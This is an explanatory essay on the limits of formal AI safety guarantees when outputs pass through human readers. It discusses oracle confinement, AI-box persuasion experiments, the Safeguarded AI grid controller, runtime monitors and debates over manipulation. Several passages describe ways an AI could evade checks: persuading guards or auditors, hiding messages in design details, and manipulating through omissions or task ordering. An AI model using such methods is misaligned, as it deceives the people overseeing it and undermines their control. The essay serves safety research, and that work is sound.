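# Human readers as a path of AI influence, and the limits of formal safety guarantees

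## The argument that guarantees stop at the reader

An AI system can affect the world either through machines and software that act on its output, or through people who read the output and then do something they would not otherwise have done. The difference matters to researchers who want mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, because engineers can often describe a machine precisely enough to prove things about it, but nobody can describe a human mind that way. One argument in AI safety concludes that such a proof may cover everything up to the moment when a person reads the output, but nothing after it.

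"Reader" here means any person who perceives an output, whether text, image, sound or a single signal. A human-mediated effect is a change in the world that happens because a reader perceived an output and then believed, felt or did something.

Two hospitals might use the same system to recommend how fast to infuse a painkiller. In the first, the recommendation goes directly to the infusion pump, which delivers the drug at that rate. In the second, the number appears on a screen and a nurse sets the pump, so the causal path from output to outcome runs through her beliefs and actions. She may accept the number, or compare it with the chart and catch a mistake. She may misread 1.0 as 10. After two odd recommendations, she may stop trusting the screen altogether, even when it is right. If the number comes with a sentence of explanation, she may remember the explanation next week and apply it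 to a patient about whom the system gave no advice.

The argument is only that having nurses on this path makes it harder to prove anything about, not that it makes the path more dangerous. Hospitals put them there for good reason. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a paper on algorithms that combine proofs with machine-learned predictions, makes a similar point about a language model that only explains a system's readings to its operator. The model is outside the automated path but can still affect consequential actions.

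### Two separate claims

Discussions of the subject often conflate the claim that an AI system's influence passes only through its readers with the claim that nobody can formally bound the influence that passes through a reader.

The claim that an AI system influences the world only through its user is a design assumption, true of some systems and false of others. It is part of the idea of an oracle, an AI system meant to affect the world only by answering questions. Sarma and Hay (2017) write in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that an oracle has no direct influence on the world "except via the user of the system". Engineers have to make this true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), no mechanical arms, little or no control over moving parts, and perhaps a concrete bunker around the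 system. If the enclosure fails, the system can act on machines without anyone reading its output.

The worry about readers comes from the same literature. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) asked how people might use and control an oracle far more intelligent than themselves. Even if the oracle is perfectly confined, somebody has to read its answers for it to be useful. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue, in a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, that such a system could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that make handing over power look both moral and profitable. It could offer a world without poverty or disease, so good intentions would not protect the user. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to their paper, adds routes that need little persuasion, such as a brilliant technology with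 a hidden flaw, or people becoming so dependent on the oracle that nobody dares switch it off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, cite the 2012 paper for the view that isolation guarantees little if the oracle's goals conflict with those of its users.

The early evidence on persuasion was thin. The companion paper describes role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and another person played its guard, with a $10 reward for not letting it out. Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to release him in three of five attempts. These informal games between humans show that argument alone can sometimes move a guard who has a reason to refuse. They don't establish a success rate for other settings, and they don't show that a message's effect has no limit or that nobody can bound it.

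The two claims also support different conclusions. A good enclosure is worth having even if readers remain vulnerable, because it removes every physical route of escape, but it does not make the answers safe. A system that runs code and writes emails has influence beyond its readers, but the difficulty of proving anything about readers still applies to the effects it has through them.

### What a formal guarantee consists of

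A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), such a proof concerns one chosen property of a simplified model and is evidence about the real world only if that model matches the system people run. A mismatch does not make the proof mathematically invalid.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a family of designs with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world. A verifier checks whether the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a weaker quantitative assurance, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

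Their formal version uses probability distributions, which assign each possibility a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers add up to 1. The world model is a function m that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ takes m and the system's policy π (its rule for choosing outputs) and returns a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system has its guarantee if the result falls in a permitted range.

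Dalrymple and colleagues add the condition that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. A model is a sound over-approximation if it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. If no real pump runs more than 3 per cent above its setting, a model that allows for up to 5 per cent is sound.

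### Outputs and outcomes

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it can check the specification "the text contains no threats" using only the text and a definition of a threat. Checking "nobody comes to harm" requires knowing what happens after the text leaves the system.

The specification over outputs is weaker because a system can meet it without constraining the outcome. For example, a recommendation of ten times the correct dose satisfies a ban on threats. On the pump's path, a world model connects the output to the outcome. If the output never exceeds 5 millilitres per hour, and the pump never runs more than 5 per cent too fast, then at most 5.25 millilitres flow in any hour. A model of the drug turns this limit into a statement about the patient. Building that model also takes work, and Dalrymple and colleagues note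 that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that have to be discovered. Still, the patient's body responds to a quantity, and pharmacologists can mark a safe range on it. The nurse's response depends on what the words mean to her, and she can also give the drug by hand, where the pump's limit does not apply.

People often use a rule about outputs as a proxy for a rule about harm. By Goodhart's law, a proxy that works well in ordinary conditions tends to fail once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a system that is forbidden to threaten its readers can still pursue a goal through them by flattering them or leaving things out.

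One advantage of rules about outputs is that people with different values can agree on them. According to the companion paper on oracles, libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but all could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. They can agree because neither condition covers what happens after the oracle answers. If the specification also forbade harm, they would have to agree on what counts as harm.

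### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument takes four lines.

1. Harm is a property of outcomes.
2. If a person reads an output, the outcome depends on that reader.
3. No sound model of the reader exists.
4. So no proof reaches the outcome.

The conclusion relies on the requirement that a world model cover every relevant effect. If the nurse's reaction is relevant and the model omits it, the proof covers nothing beyond what appears on her screen.

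Premise 1 follows from most definitions of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the patient's outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, with the default at 0.8. The screen shows 10, the nurse sets the pump to 10, and the patient ends at 0.2. The patient would have ended at 0.9 if the screen had shown 1, so the output caused harm under this definition. The same output would have caused no harm if the nurse had noticed the error and corrected it.

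A small game from Mattsson and colleagues illustrates premise 2 with exact numbers. A defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If exactly one of them picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise each gets ½. An AI system knows where the treasure is and tells the truth. Without advice, the defender expects ½. If only she reads the advice, she expects ¾, and if both players read it, she expects ½ again. By symmetry, if only the attacker reads it, the defender expects ¼. The same true advice can therefore raise her expected payoff, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on who reads it.

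Their main theorem extends the point to almost all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the advice is public and always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his, provided that he can compute whatever she can and can also solve systems of linear equations. Rewording the advice cannot prevent this; only some way of telling the two readers apart would help. Mattsson and colleagues could prove these results about readers because they defined them as players with known payoffs who choose optimally as far as their computing power allows. Nobody can define a real reader, such as a nurse, in this way, so the proofs are not a counterexample to premise 3.

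Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. *AI and World Models* (2026) nonetheless argues that a certifiable AI system needs a model of the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, including an explicit model of the common ground between system and user. It calls for symbolic or conventional software, because people cannot prove the necessary properties of a neural network. These requirements remain hard to meet. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software for verified automated workflows, leaves the person out of its formal guarantees. It treats human decisions as assumptions to record for later audit and does not claim that they are correct.

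Premise 3, read literally, is false, because a world model can be sound without predicting what the nurse will do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model specify a set of ways she might behave, without assigning probabilities to them, and that the verifier prove that the specification holds for all of them. If the set is large enough, it includes everything a real nurse could do, so the model is sound.

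Such a model would rule out every output. For any text, there is a conceivable nurse who doses correctly unless she reads it, and who then gives a fatal injection. Silence fails too, because another conceivable nurse makes her mistake only when the screen stays blank. To approve any output, someone has to exclude some behaviours from the model, and each exclusion is a factual claim about people that needs its own evidence. This leaves a narrower version of Premise 3, that no model of the reader is both sound and tight enough to approve useful outputs. That seems right for free text. It is much less obvious when the reader can act only by pressing "accept" or "reject" on a control wired to a pump with a hard limit, because the designer can then list everything she is able to do to the dose without knowing anything about her mind.

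Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can become capable enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. A system that could reliably manipulate nurses would indeed have to contain something that predicts how they behave. But a guarantee has to hold for every message and every reader, which is harder than finding one message that works on one person. A neural network can also predict people well without giving a verifier a model it can inspect.

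### Where the replies aim

Replies to the argument address different steps. In some designs, nobody has to read the system's outputs. A power-grid controller, for instance, can send its outputs to equipment through a gatekeeper, which lets an output through only after checking a proof of its safety. Premise 2 does not apply to such a system, so the argument may be entirely correct and still not concern it.

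Other researchers challenge premise 3 by measuring the reader and using an estimate in place of a sound model. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) requires the AI not to drop a correct answer that the human has already considered, and to supply the correct answer if the human lacks it at the end. In tests with simulated users and with crowdworkers, enforcing these rules predictably improved people's final decisions. That improvement is an experimental finding, and the guarantee covers only the rules. The confidence that such an estimate supports also falls with repeated use. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a model of the nurse that fails once in a thousand readings, the assured confidence after a thousand readings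 is about 37 per cent.

Another approach is to shrink the message. A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ messages. The outcome still depends on the reader, as in premise 2, but a shorter message limits how far the system can choose among her possible reactions. The companion paper on oracles considers an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which is about 1.6 bits per answer. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly, and twenty such answers can form about 3.5 billion. A short message can also do damage by being wrong, for example if the nurse asks whether an unsafe dose is safe and the answer is "yes".

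*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents one design that limits the information an oracle can transmit and another that removes its incentive to manipulate by having it choose each answer as if nobody would read it. The second design sidesteps premise 1 because its guarantee concerns how the system selects answers. That guarantee does not cover outcomes, so the nurse can still misread an answer even though it wasn't selected for its effect on her.

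The last approach accepts all three premises and denies that the conclusion follows. It compares the AI system with a reference distribution, a trusted source of outputs such as ordinary human answers. Suppose that, for any given question, the system is never more than twice as likely as the trusted source to give any particular answer. Then no consequence of reading the answer can be more than twice as likely either. This holds without a model of the reader, because a given answer affects her in the same way whichever source it comes from. The bound is relative, so if the trusted answers often lead to harm, the system's answers may do so up to twice as often. It also holds only if the system can affect the world solely through its answer, which is the design assumption that the engineers of the enclosure have to make true.

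## A power-grid controller whose outputs nobody reads

An electricity grid stores very little of the energy that passes through it, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next. In Great Britain the current alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. When people draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, while a surplus makes it rise. A large departure from 50 Hz can damage equipment or cause blackouts. Balancing the grid means adjusting generators and batteries to keep the frequency close to 50 Hz, and a computer can send those adjustments straight to the equipment without anyone having to read them.

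The grid therefore shows what a formal guarantee looks like when nobody reads the output before it takes effect. Grid balancing is one of the demonstration areas that Dalrymple (2024) proposed in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis for a research programme of the same name. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body for ambitious research, funds the programme. Dalrymple was its first director and the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His thesis (ARIA's term for a programme's founding document) turns that paper's three components (world model, safety specification and verifier) into a workflow that ends in a gatekeeper.

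Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand and that are hard because they have many interacting parts, not because theory or measurements are missing. Small errors in the starting conditions should not ruin the predictions, and operators should already have a controller to compare the new one with. Grids fit this description well, but conversations do not.

### The world model and the specification

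The first step is to build the world model. Dalrymple wants AI systems and engineers to draft it together, and teams of people to audit it, because every later proof assumes that it correctly describes what might happen. For a grid, it would contain equations that connect supply, demand and frequency, along with facts such as how quickly each power station can change its output. It also has to express two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know how often a type of generator fails, which gives them a probability. For other quantities, they can justify only a range, without saying which values in it are more likely.

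The second step is the specification, which typically has the form "if A is true of the system at time t₀, then the probability of B at time t₁ is at most p". For the grid, A might be that the frequency is within 0.2 Hz of its target at noon, and B that it is more than 0.5 Hz from the target at 12:05.

Dalrymple also gives a specification for harm, which compares the controller with doing nothing. It covers every way of filling in the unknowns under which a person would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing, and sets an upper limit on the probability that the person is harmed with the system in control. If a storm would have blacked out a hospital whatever the controller did, the blackout does not count against the controller.

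### A range in place of a forecast

A small example shows why the model does not have to predict demand exactly. Suppose that every 2,000 megawatts (MW) of mismatch moves the frequency by 1 Hz, so that

frequency = 50 + (supply − demand) / 2,000.

The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. The engineers know only that demand over the next few minutes will lie between 29,500 and 30,500 MW. The controller proposes a supply of 30,000 MW.

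If demand is 30,500 MW, supply is 500 MW short and the frequency is 49.75 Hz. If demand is 29,500 MW, the frequency is 50.25 Hz. Every demand in between gives a frequency in between, so the limit holds across the whole range and the verifier can approve the proposal. A model that forecast a demand of 30,000 MW would predict exactly 50 Hz and would almost always be slightly wrong. The model with the range is a sound over-approximation because its prediction, though less precise, is always correct as long as demand stays in the range.

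Any supply from 29,500 to 30,500 MW would pass, so the controller has some freedom to choose the cheapest or cleanest power stations. But if the engineers could only say that demand will lie between 28,800 and 31,200 MW, no supply would pass. At 30,000 MW, the frequency could be anywhere from 49.4 to 50.6 Hz, and changing the supply would bring one end of that range closer to 50 Hz but push the other further away. In this example, the verifier can approve something only if the range of demand is at most 2,000 MW wide.

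The all-inclusive model of the nurse failed in the same way, but grid engineers can narrow their range by measuring demand.

### Proof, monitor and backup

Next, the AI system supplies a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification. Finding such a proof may take an enormous search by an AI system that nobody understands or trusts. Dalrymple would therefore require a certificate with enough information for a very simple program to check the result. People can then verify the checking program and don't need to trust the system that did the search.

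For example, suppose that each minute a controller halves the frequency's distance from 50 Hz, and changes in demand then move the frequency by up to 0.1 Hz in either direction. The certificate could be the claim that once the distance is at most 0.2 Hz, it stays within that limit. To check this, the program only has to work out that 0.2/2 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the distance is within the limit one minute, it will be the next minute too, and so on for any sequence of disturbances. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences and a test can try only some of them. Dalrymple makes the same complaint about the usual ways of checking AI models, in which evaluators try a finite list of questions or skilled users look for failures.

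Real controllers are harder to verify. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote a new version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it she concedes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She suggests training a second network to serve as the certificate, since checking a certificate can take far less computation than finding one. Dalrymple had already broadened the programme to include weaker evidence, such as estimates guaranteed to approach the right probability as computing time grows. Such an estimate may still be wrong by an unknown amount when the computer stops.

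The proof also depends on the model matching the real grid. If demand reaches 31,200 MW while supply stays at 30,000 MW, the frequency drops to 49.4 Hz. A run-time monitor therefore compares incoming measurements with the model, and if they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over. The backup may be more expensive to run, but it has stronger guarantees in more situations.

A backup can even make it unnecessary to prove that the main controller is safe. Ammann has described an arrangement in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still rescue the system. Suppose the frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of its target and can drift at most 0.1 Hz further away per minute, and the backup needs one minute to stop any further drift. If the frequency is 0.25 Hz off, the main controller may continue, because after another minute the frequency would be at most 0.35 Hz off, and a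 handover would then bring it to at most 0.45 Hz. If it is already 0.35 Hz off, waiting another minute before the handover could bring it to 0.55 Hz, so the backup must take over now. The main controller can be a neural network of any size, because the proof covers only the backup and the rate of drift.

### Where people come back in

The households on the grid don't read the controller's outputs, but their behaviour determines demand, so the world model needs some description of them, which can be collective. If a million homes each draw 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1 kilowatt, and they act independently, their total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt. Ammann thinks the whole approach suits problems in which averages over many people can stand in for individuals, but not problems that depend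 on what particular people do.

The averages are reliable only if people act independently. If a tenth of the homes switch on a 3 kW kettle at the same moment, demand jumps by 300 MW, or three hundred of those standard deviations. Dalrymple mentions a slower change in the pattern of demand, caused by a lockdown during an epidemic. If each home can draw up to 10 kW, a range covering everything the households could do would be 10,000 MW wide, which is too wide to be useful. The engineers have to exclude most of that range, so the guarantee still rests on evidence about human behaviour. They are in a much better position to decide what to exclude than someone modelling the nurse, because they can check their exclusions against past demand and because only one number matters.

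The safety guarantee would depend more on assumptions about human behaviour if the controller texted households to ask them to delay their laundry, rather than just switching off car chargers for ten minutes, which involves no reader. Many people would receive the same message at once, so the modellers could no longer assume that they act independently.

A control-room operator may also read an AI's output. Dalrymple's thesis covers decision-support tools as well as autonomous controllers, and Ammann gives the example of a planning tool that makes recommendations with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. In the example above, such a tool might recommend a supply of 30,000 MW, with a proof that the frequency will stay within its limits if the operator follows the advice. If he distrusts it and sets 29,400 MW, demand of 30,500 MW would lower the frequency to 49.45 Hz. The proof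 does not cover what he does after reading the recommendation. Engineers could restore the guarantee by putting a gatekeeper after the operator, so that the equipment accepts only settings between 29,500 and 30,500 MW, whoever chooses them. This would keep the frequency within its limits, but it would not restrict anything else he might do because of what he read.

The controller avoids the problem of human readers only once it is running. At the design stage, AI systems help to write the world model, and people have to decide whether to accept it. If an AI system persuades the auditors that demand can't exceed 30,500 MW when it can, every later proof will be valid but the grid will be unsafe. Ammann argues against fully automating the modelling for a similar reason, because the AI system's mistakes or hidden aims could enter the model. Ammann also expects that as machines do more of the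 proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The auditors' task is easier than the nurse's in some ways, since they can take weeks over it and compare the claims with measurements.

### Objections about the physical world

Even without readers, critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to guarantee safety. Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about physical systems would require impossibly detailed models and measurements. For example, he thinks we should not expect a provably safe machine for making DNA to order, because predicting whether a sequence is virulent would mean simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

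Ammann replies that this confuses a precise prediction with a sound one. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement. But she says that showing none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it cannot infect people. This could be done by modelling each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins within a tiny patch of membrane. Because the test errs on the side of caution, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

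Her reply works for the grid example, where nobody needed to know the exact demand. It is less convincing for the virus, because the model of each pair of proteins would need its own sound margin of error, and biologists would have to be sure they had not missed another route into the cell. She admits that the larger biosecurity scheme she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects instead that the weights of a large AI model (the numbers that training adjusts) are far too complicated to prove things about. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that the guarantees are about the formal world model, not a large AI model. This answer is incomplete for an autonomous controller. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a certificate shows that a controller combined with a world model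 satisfies the specification, so the proof has to deal with the controller somehow. Either the controller is a small network trained to be easy to verify, or a backup makes a proof about it unnecessary.

He also calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous, meaning too loose to be useful. Ammann replies that a model can often leave out most of the detail. Her example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers modelled it by adding three imaginary springs. The robot could then win matches against human players. This shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on, but it doesn't show that the model is sound, and Ammann herself notes that the springs had no certified limit on their error. Such a limit matters more for a grid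 controller, because a slight error in its model might cause a blackout rather than a lost point.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", which suggests more than the proof establishes, but it is not a good objection to the design. The proof in the grid example shows that the frequency stays within its limits if demand stays within its range, and the monitor checks whether demand is in that range. The monitor does have to detect a departure early enough for the backup to act.

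He says a demonstration would change his mind, since he doesn't find detailed papers compelling. A working grid controller would have been a good candidate.

### The programme in late 2026

ARIA set out to produce such a controller. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. The programme funded the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which works on AI control of devices at the edge of the grid. The team reports that system operators have not adopted such methods because the methods lack safety guarantees.

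The plan changed before the second phase began. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he had stopped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the abilities he had planned to fund, even without the programme. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work to the mathematical tools. It also cancelled the second phase for physical applications, but first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended.

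According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now has £59 million and concentrates on tools for formal proof and on cybersecurity. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Grid balancing is still listed as a possible use, and Ammann leaves open another call for applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end. She attributes the change not only to the speed of AI progress but also to weaker prospects for international agreement. The original plan was made in the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, which she now considers less likely to come in time.

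None of this shows that a verified grid controller is impossible, because ARIA did not build one that failed. But ARIA reports no such controller running a live grid, so the case for one still rests on the design and smaller examples.

### Agents that already act without readers

The grid controller is a proposal, but other AI systems already act on the world without anyone reading their outputs. An AI agent with tools can write a program, run it, look at the result and decide what to do next before a person reads any of it. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line collection of biology software on its own. Researchers estimated that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Incidents in 2026 confirmed that agents act on software and networks without a reader. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK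 AI safety* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the developers that disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

The grid controller shows that AI systems can influence the world without anyone reading their outputs, whatever one thinks about the separate dispute over their influence on minds. A safety guarantee that covered only effects on readers would miss much of what these agents do.

Software is also where formal proof has its best record. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military research programme whose teams used formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, in real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a crewed helicopter. A program is easier to model than a power station or a virus because the rules of its programming language fix what each instruction does. The main obstacle has been the labour, which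 grows quickly with program size, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of it.

The new projects include work on containing AI agents. A proven software container would block routes to the outside world that bypass the reader, as the Faraday cage and the concrete bunker were supposed to do for an oracle. The proof would again hold only under certain conditions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call asks teams to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they have considered, and to submit each system to an independent team that will try to break it.

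## A chatbot and the dispute over influence on minds

A software container can stop a chatbot from running programs or reaching the internet, but it can't remove the chatbot's effect on the person who reads its replies. People use chatbots to learn things, form beliefs and make decisions, so a safety specification for a chatbot has to allow some changes in the reader's mind and rule out others.

When Dalrymple and colleagues announced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* online, a critic asked how anyone could write a specification that would let a reader's ideas change radically but not let the system drive the reader insane. The critic suggested that researchers look at mental influence early, in case it made the whole plan unworkable.

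The question is hard because the size of a change in belief doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. A correct proof that a mathematician's life's work rests on a mistake may overturn most of what she believed about her subject, and she would probably want to know. A man who half suspects that his neighbours are spying on him may need only one sympathetic sentence to become certain of it. A limit on how much beliefs may change would therefore block the proof but still allow the sentence that confirmed the man's suspicion.

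Dalrymple had also discussed defining boundaries around people that an AI system must not cross. The critic thought this was achievable but insufficient, because it would not separate desirable mental influences from undesirable ones. Both reach the mind through the eyes and ears.

### Influence through agreed goals

Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, gave his answer in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. He suggested that, until researchers solve ambitious value alignment, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving the systems' agreed goals in the world. He didn't offer a specification for minds. Ambitious value alignment is the problem of making an AI system share human values in general instead of meeting a specification for one task. By very capable systems he meant those at level 4 or above of the AI Safety Levels, a scale Anthropic devised to decide how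 strict its safeguards should be. He thought a general-purpose chatbot at that level would not be safe without value alignment.

One of his examples of a task that people could specify is building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly damaging existing structures. The robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script. Suppose a robot puts panels on a woman's roof, her bills fall, and she comes to think better of solar power. The rule allows this change of mind because the panels caused it, and installing panels was the agreed goal. The rule would forbid the robot from changing her mind directly with a speech about her grandchildren. The verifier does not have to judge whether her new opinion is sensible.

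If the robot's script has forty sentences, people can test each one beforehand, and a gatekeeper can check that the robot says nothing else. One of the paper's authors proposes a similar arrangement for machines that make DNA, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine refuses all others, so nobody has to decide on the spot whether a new sequence is dangerous. But someone who asks a chatbot about their divorce wants an answer about their own situation, which no board will have approved in advance.

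Dalrymple accepts that drawback. He argues that world-changing economic growth doesn't require people to have direct access to such general abilities, because they can agree on specifications and safeguards for narrow uses. That may be true, but he doesn't estimate how much valuable work the narrow uses would cover. Teaching, therapy, legal advice and management consist largely of changing what people think.

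### Manipulation without a message

Joe Collman replied to Dalrymple that the rule still lets a malicious superintelligence manipulate people indirectly, and that he expects more from something called "guaranteed safe". To illustrate his point with the solar panels, suppose the robots have a year to fit them on 10,000 houses, and the specification doesn't fix the order. A system trying to get the mayor re-elected could finish the districts where she needs votes first and leave the others until after polling day. Every panel would meet the specification, and the robots would always follow their script. The voters would change their minds only because an agreed goal had been achieved.

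Dalrymple had himself raised a related danger, that a malicious system could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then correctly prove that the design meets its specification. He expected a training objective called a GFlowNet to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. The objective would penalise a system for needlessly complex designs and for strongly favouring one of several equally complex solutions. If a bolt could go in any of sixteen places without affecting a bridge, the system should use each place about equally often, so that it can't use the position to send a message of its choice.

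Collman answered that a system can also manipulate by leaving things out. For example, a report on a new water plant might list only four of the five maintenance risks it should list. The shorter report is simpler, so a penalty on complexity favours it. The penalty on biased choices doesn't clearly help either, because it applies to equally complex solutions and the two reports differ in complexity. Collman granted that indirect manipulation is probably very hard without adding much complexity, but he expects systems at this level to be able to do many very hard things.

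He also doubts that a system can help in ways its designers hadn't considered and yet be unable to do harm. This objection is weak against a grid controller, since nobody needs it to help in new ways, but much stronger against a general chatbot, which people value largely because it can answer questions its designers never thought of.

### Specifications that would freeze opinion

The critic also worried that a system required to avoid every effect that might count as harmful could end up doing nothing, or could lock the world into whichever path looks least harmful. Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing is the most likely way for the approach to fail. For a chatbot, lock-in could mean confirming what its readers already think, since that would be the safest course if every important change of mind carries some risk.

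Dalrymple's remedy for lock-in is to compare the outcomes of the system's intervention with the outcomes in cases where the goal is met without it, and to penalise the difference. Suppose the goal is that patients take their blood-pressure tablets, and that 10 per cent of the patients who already take them are anxious about their health. An AI system that frightened everyone into taking the tablets might leave 90 per cent of them anxious, so it would be heavily penalised. The comparison doesn't require a definition of manipulation, but the world model still has to include people's minds to predict how anxious each reply would make them.

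Collman objected that the penalty could also discourage extra differences that people want, because a specification never includes everything they care about. For example, if most patients who take the tablets misunderstand what the tablets do, the same comparison would count against a system that explained them well.

### The demand for a model of psychology

The disagreement came up again in the comments on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She had described the approach as suited to AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had done doctoral work on program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from specifications, strongly expected the approach to fail with such systems. The commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology,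 or a specification that the AI system won't exploit it.

Ammann concedes much of this when she limits the approach to problems where averages can stand in for individuals, since a conversation depends on one particular person. Her design protects people from a dangerous system mainly by keeping them from talking to it directly. It therefore doesn't need a full model of their psychology, but it also doesn't make a general chatbot safe.

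The commenter had anticipated such an answer, and argued that advocates should say so if they propose not building such systems. If they propose using them only where people can verify "soundness and uniqueness", they should estimate what fraction of economically valuable work that covers. Uniqueness matters because when a task has only one correct output, the system cannot influence the user by choosing among correct answers. The only correct answer to a request for the thousandth prime number is 7,919, but a system asked why someone's marriage is failing can choose among thousands of truthful replies.

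Wei Dai had asked Dalrymple a similar question about an earlier plan, which would have assumed a high degree of uncertainty about human decisions without assigning them probabilities. Presumably the idea was that a system can't rely on persuading people if its actions have to succeed however they react. This would remove one reason to manipulate people, but it wouldn't stop the system from influencing them as a side effect. Wei Dai pointed out that a system can't achieve its goals without taking many actions that have butterfly effects on the future. He didn't see how the plan could allow all of those actions and still forbid propaganda.

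### Principle or present science

These exchanges don't show that a chatbot's effect on a reader is impossible to verify in principle. Verification is difficult partly because psychologists and neuroscientists don't yet know enough, and this could change. But even a perfect general theory of the brain would leave two problems.

One problem is that the verifier would need facts about the particular reader. The sentence "your father would have been proud of you" may comfort one man and distress another whose father beat him. A sound model could cover both men by including every possible life history, but it would then be almost as loose as the model that included every conceivable nurse. To tighten it, somebody would have to collect intimate facts about each user, and a chatbot with access to those facts could manipulate users more easily.

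The other problem is deciding which changes to allow. Suppose the theory predicts that after a long conversation a woman will leave her church, feel lonely for a year, and then say that she is glad she left. Scientists could confirm every part of this prediction and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have the conversation. Her own opinion doesn't settle the matter, because she might object beforehand and approve afterwards, and a successful manipulator could also leave her approving. The critic in the first discussion suspected that finding an adequate specification would be about as hard as ambitious value alignment, and Dalrymple seems to agree in the case of chatbots.

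Some harms are easier to specify. A developer could require that a chatbot not raise its users' rate of hospital admission for psychosis by more than one in 100,000. Experiments can estimate average effects like this one, although an estimate from past users doesn't prove anything about the next user or the next version of the chatbot. The requirement also covers only a small part of what people fear, since a chatbot could meet it and still persuade thousands of people to enter bad marriages.

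### One doctor and several definitions

A specification has to distinguish persuasion by reasons from manipulation if it allows a chatbot to change people's minds by argument, but not if it limits the system to an approved script. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make this distinction when people influence each other. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) reviews these proposals and combines them into a definition for AI systems that act only through text.

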